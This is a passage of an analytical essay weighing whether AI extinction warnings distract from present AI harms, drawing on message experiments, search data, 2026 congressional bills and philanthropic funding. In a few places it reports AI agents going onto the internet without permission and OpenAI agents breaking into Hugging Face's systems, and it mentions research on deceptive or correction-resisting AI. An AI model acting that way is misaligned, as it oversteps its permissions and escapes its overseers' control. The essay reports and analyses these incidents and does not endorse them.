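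Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message scored higher the more often people picked it as most likely to make them act and the less often they picked it as least likely. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important.

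Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also scored well, and their scores varied least between wordings. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about mental health also scored badly, but mainly because of one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to involve the public in reducing AI risks, did the work with the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously. They wanted to find out how to build public pressure for laws that would reduce it, and concluded that campaigners should start with a different issue. They had no obvious interest in making extinction look unimportant, but they weren't neutral, because Seismic's earlier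 polling had already pointed them towards jobs and relationships.

The ranking is good evidence of which themes do better when compared directly, but it doesn't measure how strong any of them is. One theme has to come last, even if all six would move many people to act. Extinction's low score also doesn't mean that people reject every warning of catastrophe. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could kill on a catastrophic scale, did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

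The result counts against the distraction argument. If people are more concerned about jobs and children than about extinction when they must choose, concern about extinction is unlikely to displace those concerns among the public. It could still do so among officials or donors who find the argument for extinction risk more convincing than most people do.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern will spread from present harms to catastrophic ones. Public anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might help against catastrophe as well. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. A campaign for broader rules might then find less support than before, because the public would already have a law.

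Weber described a similar danger, which she called "single action bias". People who worry about a risk often take one step against it and then stop, because that step relieves the worry even if it isn't the most effective one. Among the farmers she discussed, those who could store grain on their farms were less likely to irrigate or to have crop insurance. She was writing about protections against the same risk, but if voters think of "AI" as a single risk, a law against one AI harm could reduce the pressure for laws against the others, even if people still think those harms are just as likely and serious.

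### Experiments from 2026

A larger British trial also found extinction to be a weak message. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extinction scored 14 out of 100 on the index of mobilisation, compared with 100 for environmental harms, 58 for jobs and 38 for harm to relationships. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded some behaviour as well as stated intentions.

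The two tests gave similar results for extinction but not for jobs, which ranked first in the American test and well below environmental harms in the British one. The American test had no environmental theme, which may explain part of the difference. The tests had similar purposes. Social Change Lab planned a workshop for campaigners as well as open publication in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The results help campaigners choose a topic, but they don't show whether reading about extinction makes people less willing to act on other harms.

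Extinction may also be a weak message only while it stays abstract. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of message tests that the polling firm Engagious ran in the summer of 2026. In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which had a sizeable persuasive effect. News of the incident had spread between the two rounds, so the new wording may not account for the whole effect. Still, if real incidents make catastrophe easier to imagine, it could compete for public concern more strongly than it did when Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in early 2024.

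Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% of all voters did both, while a quarter thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list. Because this belief so rarely affects voters' priorities, it can't displace much else from them.

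The research that comes closest to asking people how to divide a budget is about extinction from any cause. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and participants thought that preventing extinction deserved much more of society's resources. But people can want more money for one purpose without wanting less for another, especially when nobody asks them where the money should come from.

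There seems to be no published experiment in which people read about AI catastrophe and then divided a budget between catastrophe and present harms. Such an experiment would need to let participants take money from elsewhere, such as roads or tax cuts. If they could spend only on the two kinds of AI harm, every extra dollar for catastrophe would have to come from spending on present harms, and the results would show crowding out regardless of what participants wanted. The experiment would be more informative if the participants were the civil servants and foundation staff who make these decisions.

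## Public attention after the extinction warnings of 2023 and 2026

Participants in the headline experiments read five short texts once. By contrast, warnings that AI could end humanity were in the news for weeks in the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026. Each surge was somewhat like a natural experiment, because it changed what people read and heard and was outside researchers' control. But neither surge had a comparison group that the warnings did not reach, which a good natural experiment needs.

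### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's pause letter followed on 22 March. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Time* magazine for shutting down AI development. In early May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out on 30 May. The quarrel over the pause letter also made the news, and Bristow and colleagues write that it made more people aware of the tension between the two camps.

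In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to those who worry about catastrophe, complained that people kept asserting or denying, without looking at evidence, that extinction warnings distract from present harms. He looked at Google searches, Twitter followers, new policies, charitable grants and a parallel from environmentalism.

His search data began in January 2022 and covered 14 topics: four harms or fields of study, five critics of the AI industry and five organisations. Searches for 11 of the 14 were higher after the surge than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the surge. Grunewald then tried to separate the effect of the warnings from the general excitement about AI. In outline, his model was

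interest in a topic = a + b·(interest in extinction risk) + c·(interest in AI generally) + error,

where b is the effect he wanted to estimate. The table gives the four harms or fields, and the two other topics for which the interval for b excluded zero. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Search topic | Change after the surge | Estimated effect of interest in extinction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
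| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) |
| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) |
| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −0.5 | +0.1 (−0.16 to 0.30) |
| Emily Bender | −0.1 | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) |

Grunewald concluded that interest in extinction had not reduced interest in present harms, with the possible exception of copyright. The interval for AI ethics is also entirely below zero, though the effect is small. Copyright is a poor measure because most people who search for it are not thinking about AI. The two clear gains were for a critic and a campaign group, perhaps because journalists covering the warnings asked critics to respond and readers then looked them up. If so, the critics gained publicity, but readers were not necessarily interested in the harms they work on.

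As a check, Grunewald ran the same model on people who warn about extinction. The estimated effect on searches for Yudkowsky was only 0.1, a quarter of the effect on searches for Bender, who thinks the warnings are hype. The model barely detected this obvious effect, so it is probably missing a good deal else.

The larger problem is that there is no control group. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 alone would have raised searches for algorithmic bias by 0.8 standard deviations, the warnings could have lowered them by 0.3 and still left the observed rise of 0.5. Adjusting for general interest in AI solves this only if that variable captures everything else that changed in 2023. If the warnings themselves made people more curious about AI, the adjustment also removes part of their effect. Grunewald admits that there are probably confounders and calls this evidence weak. A better test would compare countries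 where newspapers covered ChatGPT equally but gave the warnings different amounts of space.

His other measures support the same conclusion but have the same weakness. People who work on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the surge as before it, and three of them, Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, had a sudden jump in followers. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33m over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. That is nearly four times as much per year, but grant decisions can take months, so the foundation may have made this one before the warnings.

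Biden's executive order, issued that October, covered present harms at length. At the British AI Safety Summit in November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk, and one was about democracy, rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but weaker than the evidence against it from the order, because an international meeting has reason to concentrate on global dangers and the organisers had said other bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

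The environmental parallel is air pollution, which contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide and gets less attention than climate change. Santosh Harish, an air pollution expert, did not think climate change had been a distraction. He said rich countries turned to climate change after getting their air pollution under control, and poor countries never forgot about pollution. Grunewald was less sure, since deaths from air pollution might have fallen faster if climate change had not competed for attention.

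Public interest in extinction soon fell back. In late 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues reported little strong evidence that prominent warnings since ChatGPT's launch had increased public interest in regulating AI. If so, the 2023 surge was a weak test of the distraction argument, because it could have drawn little attention away from present harms.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving the AI company Anthropic, which he had joined from OpenAI that May. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the risk above 10%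 within ten years.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the post at more than 110m views on 9 September, and the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) put it at more than 150m two days later. X counted a view each time it displayed the post, so fewer people must have read it. Coxon had asked only about ten people to share it, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, but one well-known AI researcher passed it on to 50,000 followers within ten minutes. Coxon then appeared on CNN, and late-night hosts and church groups took up the subject.

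Other measures of attention to extinction also jumped. Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold to a record, according to *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in the *Hindustan Times*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sold more copies in a day than it usually did in a week. Palisade Research, a non-profit that depends mainly on grants, received several donations from individuals, including one of $40,000.

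All of these figures are about extinction. Testing the distraction argument would require a matching count of news stories or searches about fraud, bias or deepfakes before and after 8 September, and nobody appears to have published one. The same report describes the panic as the tipping point of a backlash that had been building for months over AI surveillance cameras, data centres and the threat to jobs. On that account, anger about present harms helped the extinction warning to spread.

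The politicians' response is easier to date. The dates come from a list of bills in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) and, for the last entry, from The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal in Congress |
|---|---|
| July | Frontier Act, with audits of AI developers and a power to suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
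| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act, requiring developers to be able to shut advanced systems down |
| 3 September | Plan for a ban on superintelligence announced |
| 9 September | Stop Rogue AI Act announced, with federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
| 23–24 September | Superintelligence ban introduced in both chambers |

Three of the five came before Coxon resigned. In July and August, AI companies had disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone onto the internet without permission. In the worst incident, groups of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Coxon's post added urgency to a subject Congress had already taken up. Within days, dozens of members were promoting proposals, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

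Bills on AI catastrophe can't have taken much legislative time from bills on present harms, because none was close to passing. But The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that when Congress returned on 14 September, the House had only four working days left before the midterm election campaign. A catastrophe bill that reached the floor that week could well have displaced other business.

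### Extinction compared with the summer's hacks

In October 2026 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did, published an essay on the Coxon affair. They believe the people giving the warnings are sincere but wrong, and that the warnings are counterproductive for AI safety. They also argue that a "warped media environment" gives extinction more attention than dangers supported by better evidence.

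Their main example is the agent hacks, which produced a "smattering" of headlines, orders of magnitude fewer than Coxon's resignation. They think the difference is easy to explain, because hacks are in the news every day, these did no known harm to ordinary people, and nobody needs to be told why extinction is frightening. The circumstances in 2026 also differed from those of earlier warnings. Safety researchers were already anxious and eager to talk to journalists once there was a story, and the public learned that many executives thought the danger was high and were carrying on regardless.

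They give no count of stories, but the direction is hard to doubt. It is less clear that coverage of Coxon's warning crowded out coverage of the hacks. The hacks already received little coverage in July and August, before he had said anything, so coverage of his warning cannot have caused that.

After 8 September the hacks got more attention. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI incident. The next day Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the incident, and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company asking for information. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act also cited the incident. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, but at least in Congress the extinction warning seems to have drawn attention to the better-grounded danger. The hacks were a special case, though, because they are an obvious example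 of losing control of AI. A journalist writing about extinction has much less reason to mention a biased loan decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor also note that although concern about AI is high, its salience is very low. In Gallup's polls, about half a percent of respondents name AI, or the advance of computers and technology, as the most important issue. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of these respondents are thinking of something like a local data centre. Jain's survey found a higher figure, 6%, but voters could name two issues.

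That share is so small that extinction and present AI harms are hardly competing to be voters' top concern, which is the economy or some other issue. Warnings of extinction might even draw more attention to AI as a whole, which would give campaigners on fraud or surveillance a larger audience. The change in Gallup's figure after 8 September would be better evidence of this than its level.

### The complaint in its 2026 form

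The distraction argument returned within days of Coxon's post. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote that constant talk of the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse. His first reaction, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, was that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but gave a plausible account of how people in the labs think.

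His argument is about money and power more than attention. He says that investors put in billions more each time someone warns that AI will kill everyone, and that a decade of warnings has therefore made the leading companies richer and concentrated power in their hands. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes the same point more bluntly, arguing that a machine that could destroy everyone sounds like one worth a large share of society's resources.

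The sequence Marcus describes would also appear if advances in AI caused both the warnings and the investment, an objection Swoboda and colleagues made about 2023. Unlike the 2023 warnings, Coxon's post had its effect within a single day, so an economist could compare the terms on which AI companies raised money just before and after it. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development four days later, and investors' reactions to the two statements would be difficult to separate.

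Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, is closer to the original complaint. The science writer Philip Ball lists fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright breaches and deepfakes that undermine democracy as dangers that urgently need laws. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but he cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who says that claims about existential threats can become a smokescreen for real dangers whether or not anyone intends it.

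Ball also thinks the warnings misdirect responsibility, as Gebru and her colleagues had said of the pause letter. Reporters described OpenAI's model as having "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for the test and its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. On this view, the incident was a failure of OpenAI's security. The senators do not seem to have been misled, since they sent their questions to OpenAI's chief executive.

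In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a longer article published that October, Ball argued that the industry had set the terms of the debate, that interviewers assumed the people who build AI must know best, and that few asked where Hubinger's 10% came from. If that is right, the warnings displaced people as well as topics from the discussion. Counting who appeared on news programmes in September would test this. Grunewald's follower figures suggest that critics gained an audience in 2023, but they don't measure how often critics were invited to explain the subject on television.

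Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that the whole dispute over extinction warnings, including the attempts to debunk them, has overshadowed careful study of how AI might cause serious damage.

### Narayanan's change of mind

Narayanan co-wrote one of the 2023 objections to the extinction statement. When Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments in 2025, he said publicly that he had been wrong about whether such warnings distract from present harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier and had said so in talks and on podcasts.

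He separated two versions of the argument. The first, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, is about individual opinion. The second is about the coalitions of campaigners who influence policy, and says that safety advocates might win at the expense of those working on ethics. He thought events had not borne out the second version either. He said each coalition had often benefited from the other's work since Biden's 2023 order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

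The 2026 essay doesn't withdraw any of this. It complains that the media favour extinction over other dangers, but neither version covered news coverage. It does not claim that the public has become less worried about bias or that campaigners on present harms have lost ground. Both positions can be true. During the pandemic, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not.

The essay also treats the contrast between well-grounded and speculative dangers as the important one. Several of the dangers that Narayanan and Kapoor want taken more seriously are catastrophic, including pandemics and a cascade of failures that takes down the internet. They agree with safety researchers that governments spend far too little on such dangers. They cite a 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned that a respiratory disease could kill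 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. They also worry about slow damage, such as chatbots taking readers away from news sites. Grunewald had suggested the same contrast in 2023, because people who object to extinction warnings usually do so because they doubt that the risk is real, not because it is far off.

The word "counterproductive" is the hardest to reconcile with what Narayanan said in 2025. If extinction warnings worsen policy on grounded dangers, one coalition is harming the other's work, which contradicts his statement. But the warnings might worsen only policy on extinction itself, by promoting the wrong remedies, in which case the two statements are consistent.

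### Complements, and harm in the other direction

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes extinction risk very seriously, went further than Narayanan. He argued in 2025 that people should generally assume it is false that concern about one AI harm distracts from another. He thought that learning one way AI is frightening does not usually make another seem less frightening, and may make it seem more so. In his view, most measures against one kind of harm are neutral or helpful for the other.

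He allows three exceptions. Anyone with a fixed sum to spend on reducing harm has to choose which harms to address. Some quick remedies for today's systems would not work on more powerful ones. In politics, opponents of a person who lists five concerns may attack the weakest and ignore the rest. These exceptions are large, since the distraction argument matters most in budgets and politics. His case is stronger about what people believe than about how a ministry or foundation uses its staff.

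Mowshowitz also thinks the ethics agenda has harmed work on catastrophe by "poisoning the well" for it. He wrote that the word "safety" had become so unpopular with the Trump administration and many members of Congress that it was hard to get a hearing. Yet the same people were willing to discuss existential risk once someone had the chance to explain it.

Some events of September 2026 fit this. Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, supported working with a Democrat on a bill about nuclear and biological threats, and the Republican Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. President Trump fits less well, because he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". His administration also objects to burdensome AI regulation in general, which could explain its dislike of safety rules without any influence from the ethics camp.

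One reader replied to Mowshowitz that halting AI development would reduce many present harms as well as the risk of extinction, whereas fixing present harms one at a time could draw money and talented people away from research on controlling advanced AI. The reader overstates the benefits of a halt, which would stop new systems but leave existing deepfake tools and hiring software in use. Data on searches and headlines can't settle whether work on present harms diverts money and researchers.

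## How research and charitable money are divided

A researcher who spends a year studying how to control advanced AI can't spend that year on biased hiring software, and a foundation can give away each dollar only once. The two kinds of work are therefore more likely to compete for researchers' time and donors' money than for public concern, since people can worry about both.

### Two groups of researchers

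In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They define safety as work on keeping AI systems under control, including very capable systems that might deceive people, and ethics as work on fairness, accountability and harm to society. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, leaving 6,442.

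Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as safety if all its matching terms came from the safety list, as ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They classified authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

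Of these links, 83.1% joined two people in the same group. If members of two groups of similar size chose co-authors regardless of field, the figure would be about half, so the separation is real. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of links stayed within the group, and among ethics researchers 68.2% did. Those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. This calculation matches the reported figure only if there is no separate category for mixed authors, who have used the vocabulary of both fields and made up 51% of the authors with two or more papers. Roytburg and Miller apparently left these people out or assigned them to one side, so the 83.1% figure probably overstates the separation.

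The distance between the groups is also modest. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Pairs of ethics researchers were connected slightly less often than these mixed pairs, at 15.0%, and pairs of safety researchers more often, at 23.6%.

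Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between safety and ethics research depends on very few people, because 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields run through the best-connected 1% of authors. The figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence comes from a few people in the network having a great many co-authors, not from the divide between the fields.

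### What growth or decline would show

The divide between safety and ethics researchers does not mean that one field crowds out the other, since two groups that never write papers together can both grow, and close collaborators can compete for the same grant. The divide does weaken the claim that the two kinds of work support each other, because methods spread more slowly between people who don't work together. Roytburg and Miller give the example of tools that safety researchers built for inspecting the inside of a model, which could help ethics researchers audit it for bias.

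If both fields grew, that would show that safety had not shrunk ethics, but ethics might have grown faster without it. A decline in ethics would be more worrying, though it could come from a change in vocabulary. A researcher who used to write about "hate speech", a term on the ethics list, may now do much the same work but write about "guardrails", which is on the safety list.

Roytburg and Miller plot the yearly growth of the two fields but do not analyse the trend. Their data for the last year are incomplete because NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, had not yet published their 2025 papers in the official collections. The nearly equal totals for the whole period are weak evidence of the balance of effort, because two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics and fairness and supplied 1,349 of the papers, while the one that specialises in secure and trustworthy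 machine learning supplied 112.

The same data could support a better test. If the extinction warnings of 2023 drew people out of ethics, authors who had already published on ethics should have moved to safety more often after the warnings than before, and more often than safety authors moved to ethics. The test would also have to include new doctoral students, who can choose either field without abandoning earlier work. Many of them have only one paper, so the author network leaves them out.

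### Safety research on ordinary reliability

A safety paper in this collection does not have to be about catastrophe. The list of safety terms includes "existential risk", but also "explainability" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). One example of safety research in the instructions to the language model was a method for making chatbots less likely to produce harmful content.

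*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 AI safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search completed in November 2023, and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that perform badly because some of their training data are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly, along with mathematical work on agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction.

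The search partly explains this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians routinely call a method "robust" if it tolerates bad data. They also left out most preprints, as well as online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people worried about catastrophe publish much of their work. The review is good evidence that a large body of research on ordinary reliability existed by 2023, but it is a poor guide to how much of all safety research that work makes up, especially now.

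Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest that attention to existential risk has "perhaps" overshadowed this engineering work. By their count, publications have grown since 2016, so any overshadowing did not stop the field from expanding. They also think that presenting safety as a matter of extinction could put off researchers who come to it for other reasons, and make people who doubt the extinction risk resist safety measures in general. The field's reputation could then crowd out work even if no one moved any money. A review of published papers can't detect this effect, because it can't count papers that were never written.

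Any count of funding also depends on how AI safety is defined. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field should include all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and observes that people in the field often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Under this definition, nearly all of the 6,442 conference papers would be safety research, and a grant for "AI safety" could pay for any of them.

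### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risk from AI. It reports its totals in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and lists its grants in *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

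Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations that wants people to have more say over AI. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, announced the coalition in October 2025, and the Ford Foundation published *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* in May 2026.

| Funder | Purpose | Approved or recommended | Pledged or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168m in 2024; $351m in 2025 | Over $1bn in 2026 |
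| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-term survival, mostly AI safety | $34.3m in 2025 | $20m–$40m in 2026, including climate and animal welfare |
| Humanity AI | AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security | $8m to named projects by May 2026 | $500m over five years |

None of these columns measures money received. Coefficient Giving counts a grant when it commits the money, even if the work will take years. Its 2026 total includes $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70m over two years for the safety laboratory Redwood Research. Only $6.2m of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.3m had been paid out when the fund announced its recommendations.

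Humanity AI's "more than $18 million" included money it had not yet awarded. It gave ten organisations $500,000 each, including DAIR, whose founder had criticised the pause letter in 2023. Another $3m went to a project on how communities can influence AI. The remaining $10m was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched on 10 September.

Humanity AI's $500m pledge averages $100m a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352m in named grants in August 2026 alone, 44 times the $8m that Humanity AI had awarded by May. But the $8m comes only from the coalition's shared fund, while the pledge also includes grants that each foundation makes separately.

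Some of the largest new sums belong on neither side. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, pledged to give away $1bn over the next year (Fortune, 2026). Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists the purposes as jobs and the economy, curing diseases, "AI resilience" and future programmes. By then the foundation had awarded $50m to community organisations. In October it gave another $50m to 163 charities exploring how AI could help with local services, the arts and journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

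The Gates Foundation promised at least $1bn over two years to widen access to AI, with 40% for education, 40% for health care and the rest for farming and data, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). Most of this money will help people use AI, not protect them from it. Counting it as spending on present harms would nearly eliminate the gap between funding for present harms and funding for catastrophic risks, but a charity that helps people challenge unfair automated decisions would have no more money than before.

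### Whether the funders draw on the same pool

A tenfold difference in funding would be evidence of crowding out only if some of the larger sum would otherwise have gone to present harms. That is unlikely for Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and its other main causes are global health, farm animal welfare and protection against pandemics. Without the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, Moskovitz and Tuna would more plausibly have funded malaria nets than audits of hiring software.

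Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, joined to work on global health and was at first sceptical of the interest in AI. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes an interview in which he was asked about the charge that such giving neglects the American institutions that made the fortunes possible. He said that Coefficient Giving funds some domestic work, but not more, because other donors already serve that area comparatively well. Much of what Humanity AI supports, such as American civil rights and labour groups, is domestic work of this kind.

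If Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety displaced anything, it was probably another of its own causes, but spending on those has grown too. Berger expected to give away $2bn in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, although Coefficient Giving described that increase as a one-off. It also put $10m–$30m into a call for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). This is at most 3% of its expected spending on AI safety, but it shows that a donor interested in catastrophe can also pay for other work on AI's effects.

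The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a clearer case of a shared pool, because it made its 2025 grants for both kinds of work in a single round. Twelve evaluators estimated how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant, much like the planner in the worked example. Three of them, including Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, were there to look for projects on fairness, and another three, including Mowshowitz, for projects on freedom. Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the results.

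The fund had expected the fairness and freedom evaluators to recommend $2m–$4m each. The fairness evaluators recommended $1.8m and the freedom evaluators recommended $14.0m. The round as a whole gave out far more than the planned $10m–$20m, so a shortage of money can't explain the low figure for fairness. The fairness evaluators may have found fewer projects they wanted to fund, or Tallinn may have given their choices less weight.

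The evaluators also often recommended projects outside their own subject. The fairness evaluators' recommendations accounted for 5% of the money, but projects that applicants described as being about fairness received $14.3m, or 42%. Most of that $14.3m went to projects that applicants said also served freedom.

Some ethics researchers gained from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, entirely on the advice of the fairness evaluators. It planned another $2m–$4m for fairness in 2026, in a call for applications that also quotes the 2023 statement on extinction. The fund might not have existed without Tallinn's interest in catastrophe.

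The fund could still draw money away from other causes through its matching pledges. About $9.7m of the 2025 total was available only to organisations that raised money from other donors, and Tallinn added to each outside gift at an agreed rate. Matching makes a gift to these organisations more attractive than the same gift elsewhere, so some donors may have switched from other causes. Others may have given more overall, as households did after the tornadoes that Deryugina and Marx studied.

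Competition will probably be stronger for money not yet committed to a cause. The Next Web cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and employees of Anthropic have about $370bn for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, they would give $37bn, dozens of times what Coefficient Giving and Humanity AI together spend on AI. Many of these donors have not settled on a cause, so an argument about extinction could change where they give. They also know the industry from inside and may find that argument more persuasive than the public does.

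In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen suspects that Moskovitz, Tallinn and donors from the AI companies depend heavily on the value of AI investments. A crash would cut safety funding, though the older foundations behind Humanity AI might suffer less if their endowments are more diversified. A crash would also be a useful test, because if safety grants fell by half and the same donors gave no more to work on present harms, that would show the two had not been competing for their money.

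### What Humanity AI's founders were responding to

Catastrophe framing could also increase funding for work on present harms, by provoking other donors to pay for what they think it neglects. Grunewald noted that Ford's support for one campaign group grew in 2023, and a $500m coalition would be a much larger example.

The founders gave different reasons. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". The announcement described workers worried about their jobs and artists worried about their intellectual property. Ford cited a survey in which 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) traces public anxiety to the question of "who gets a say".

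None of these documents mentions extinction or says that safety donors have taken too much of the money. The reasons they give are the industry's power and public concern about AI. Press releases contain only the reasons funders want to publicise, so some founders may privately have wanted to counter the warnings of catastrophe. The open call began two days after Coxon's resignation, but this timing is no evidence of such a motive, because Humanity AI had announced in May that the call would come that summer.

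The coalition describes its grants as new investments in AI, but they may not add to total charitable spending. A foundation with an endowment can spend only a limited amount each year without shrinking the endowment. Unless the ten foundations raise their total spending, the $500m will come from their other programmes, and may displace work unrelated to AI, such as arts or education.

### Whether people are scarcer than money

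If money is plentiful and qualified people are scarce, a large safety budget could harm work on present problems by hiring away the people who do it. Coefficient Giving says that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It also says that its own growth is limited mainly by staff time. These are separate shortages, because having too few grantmakers can delay spending even when plenty of researchers are waiting for funding.

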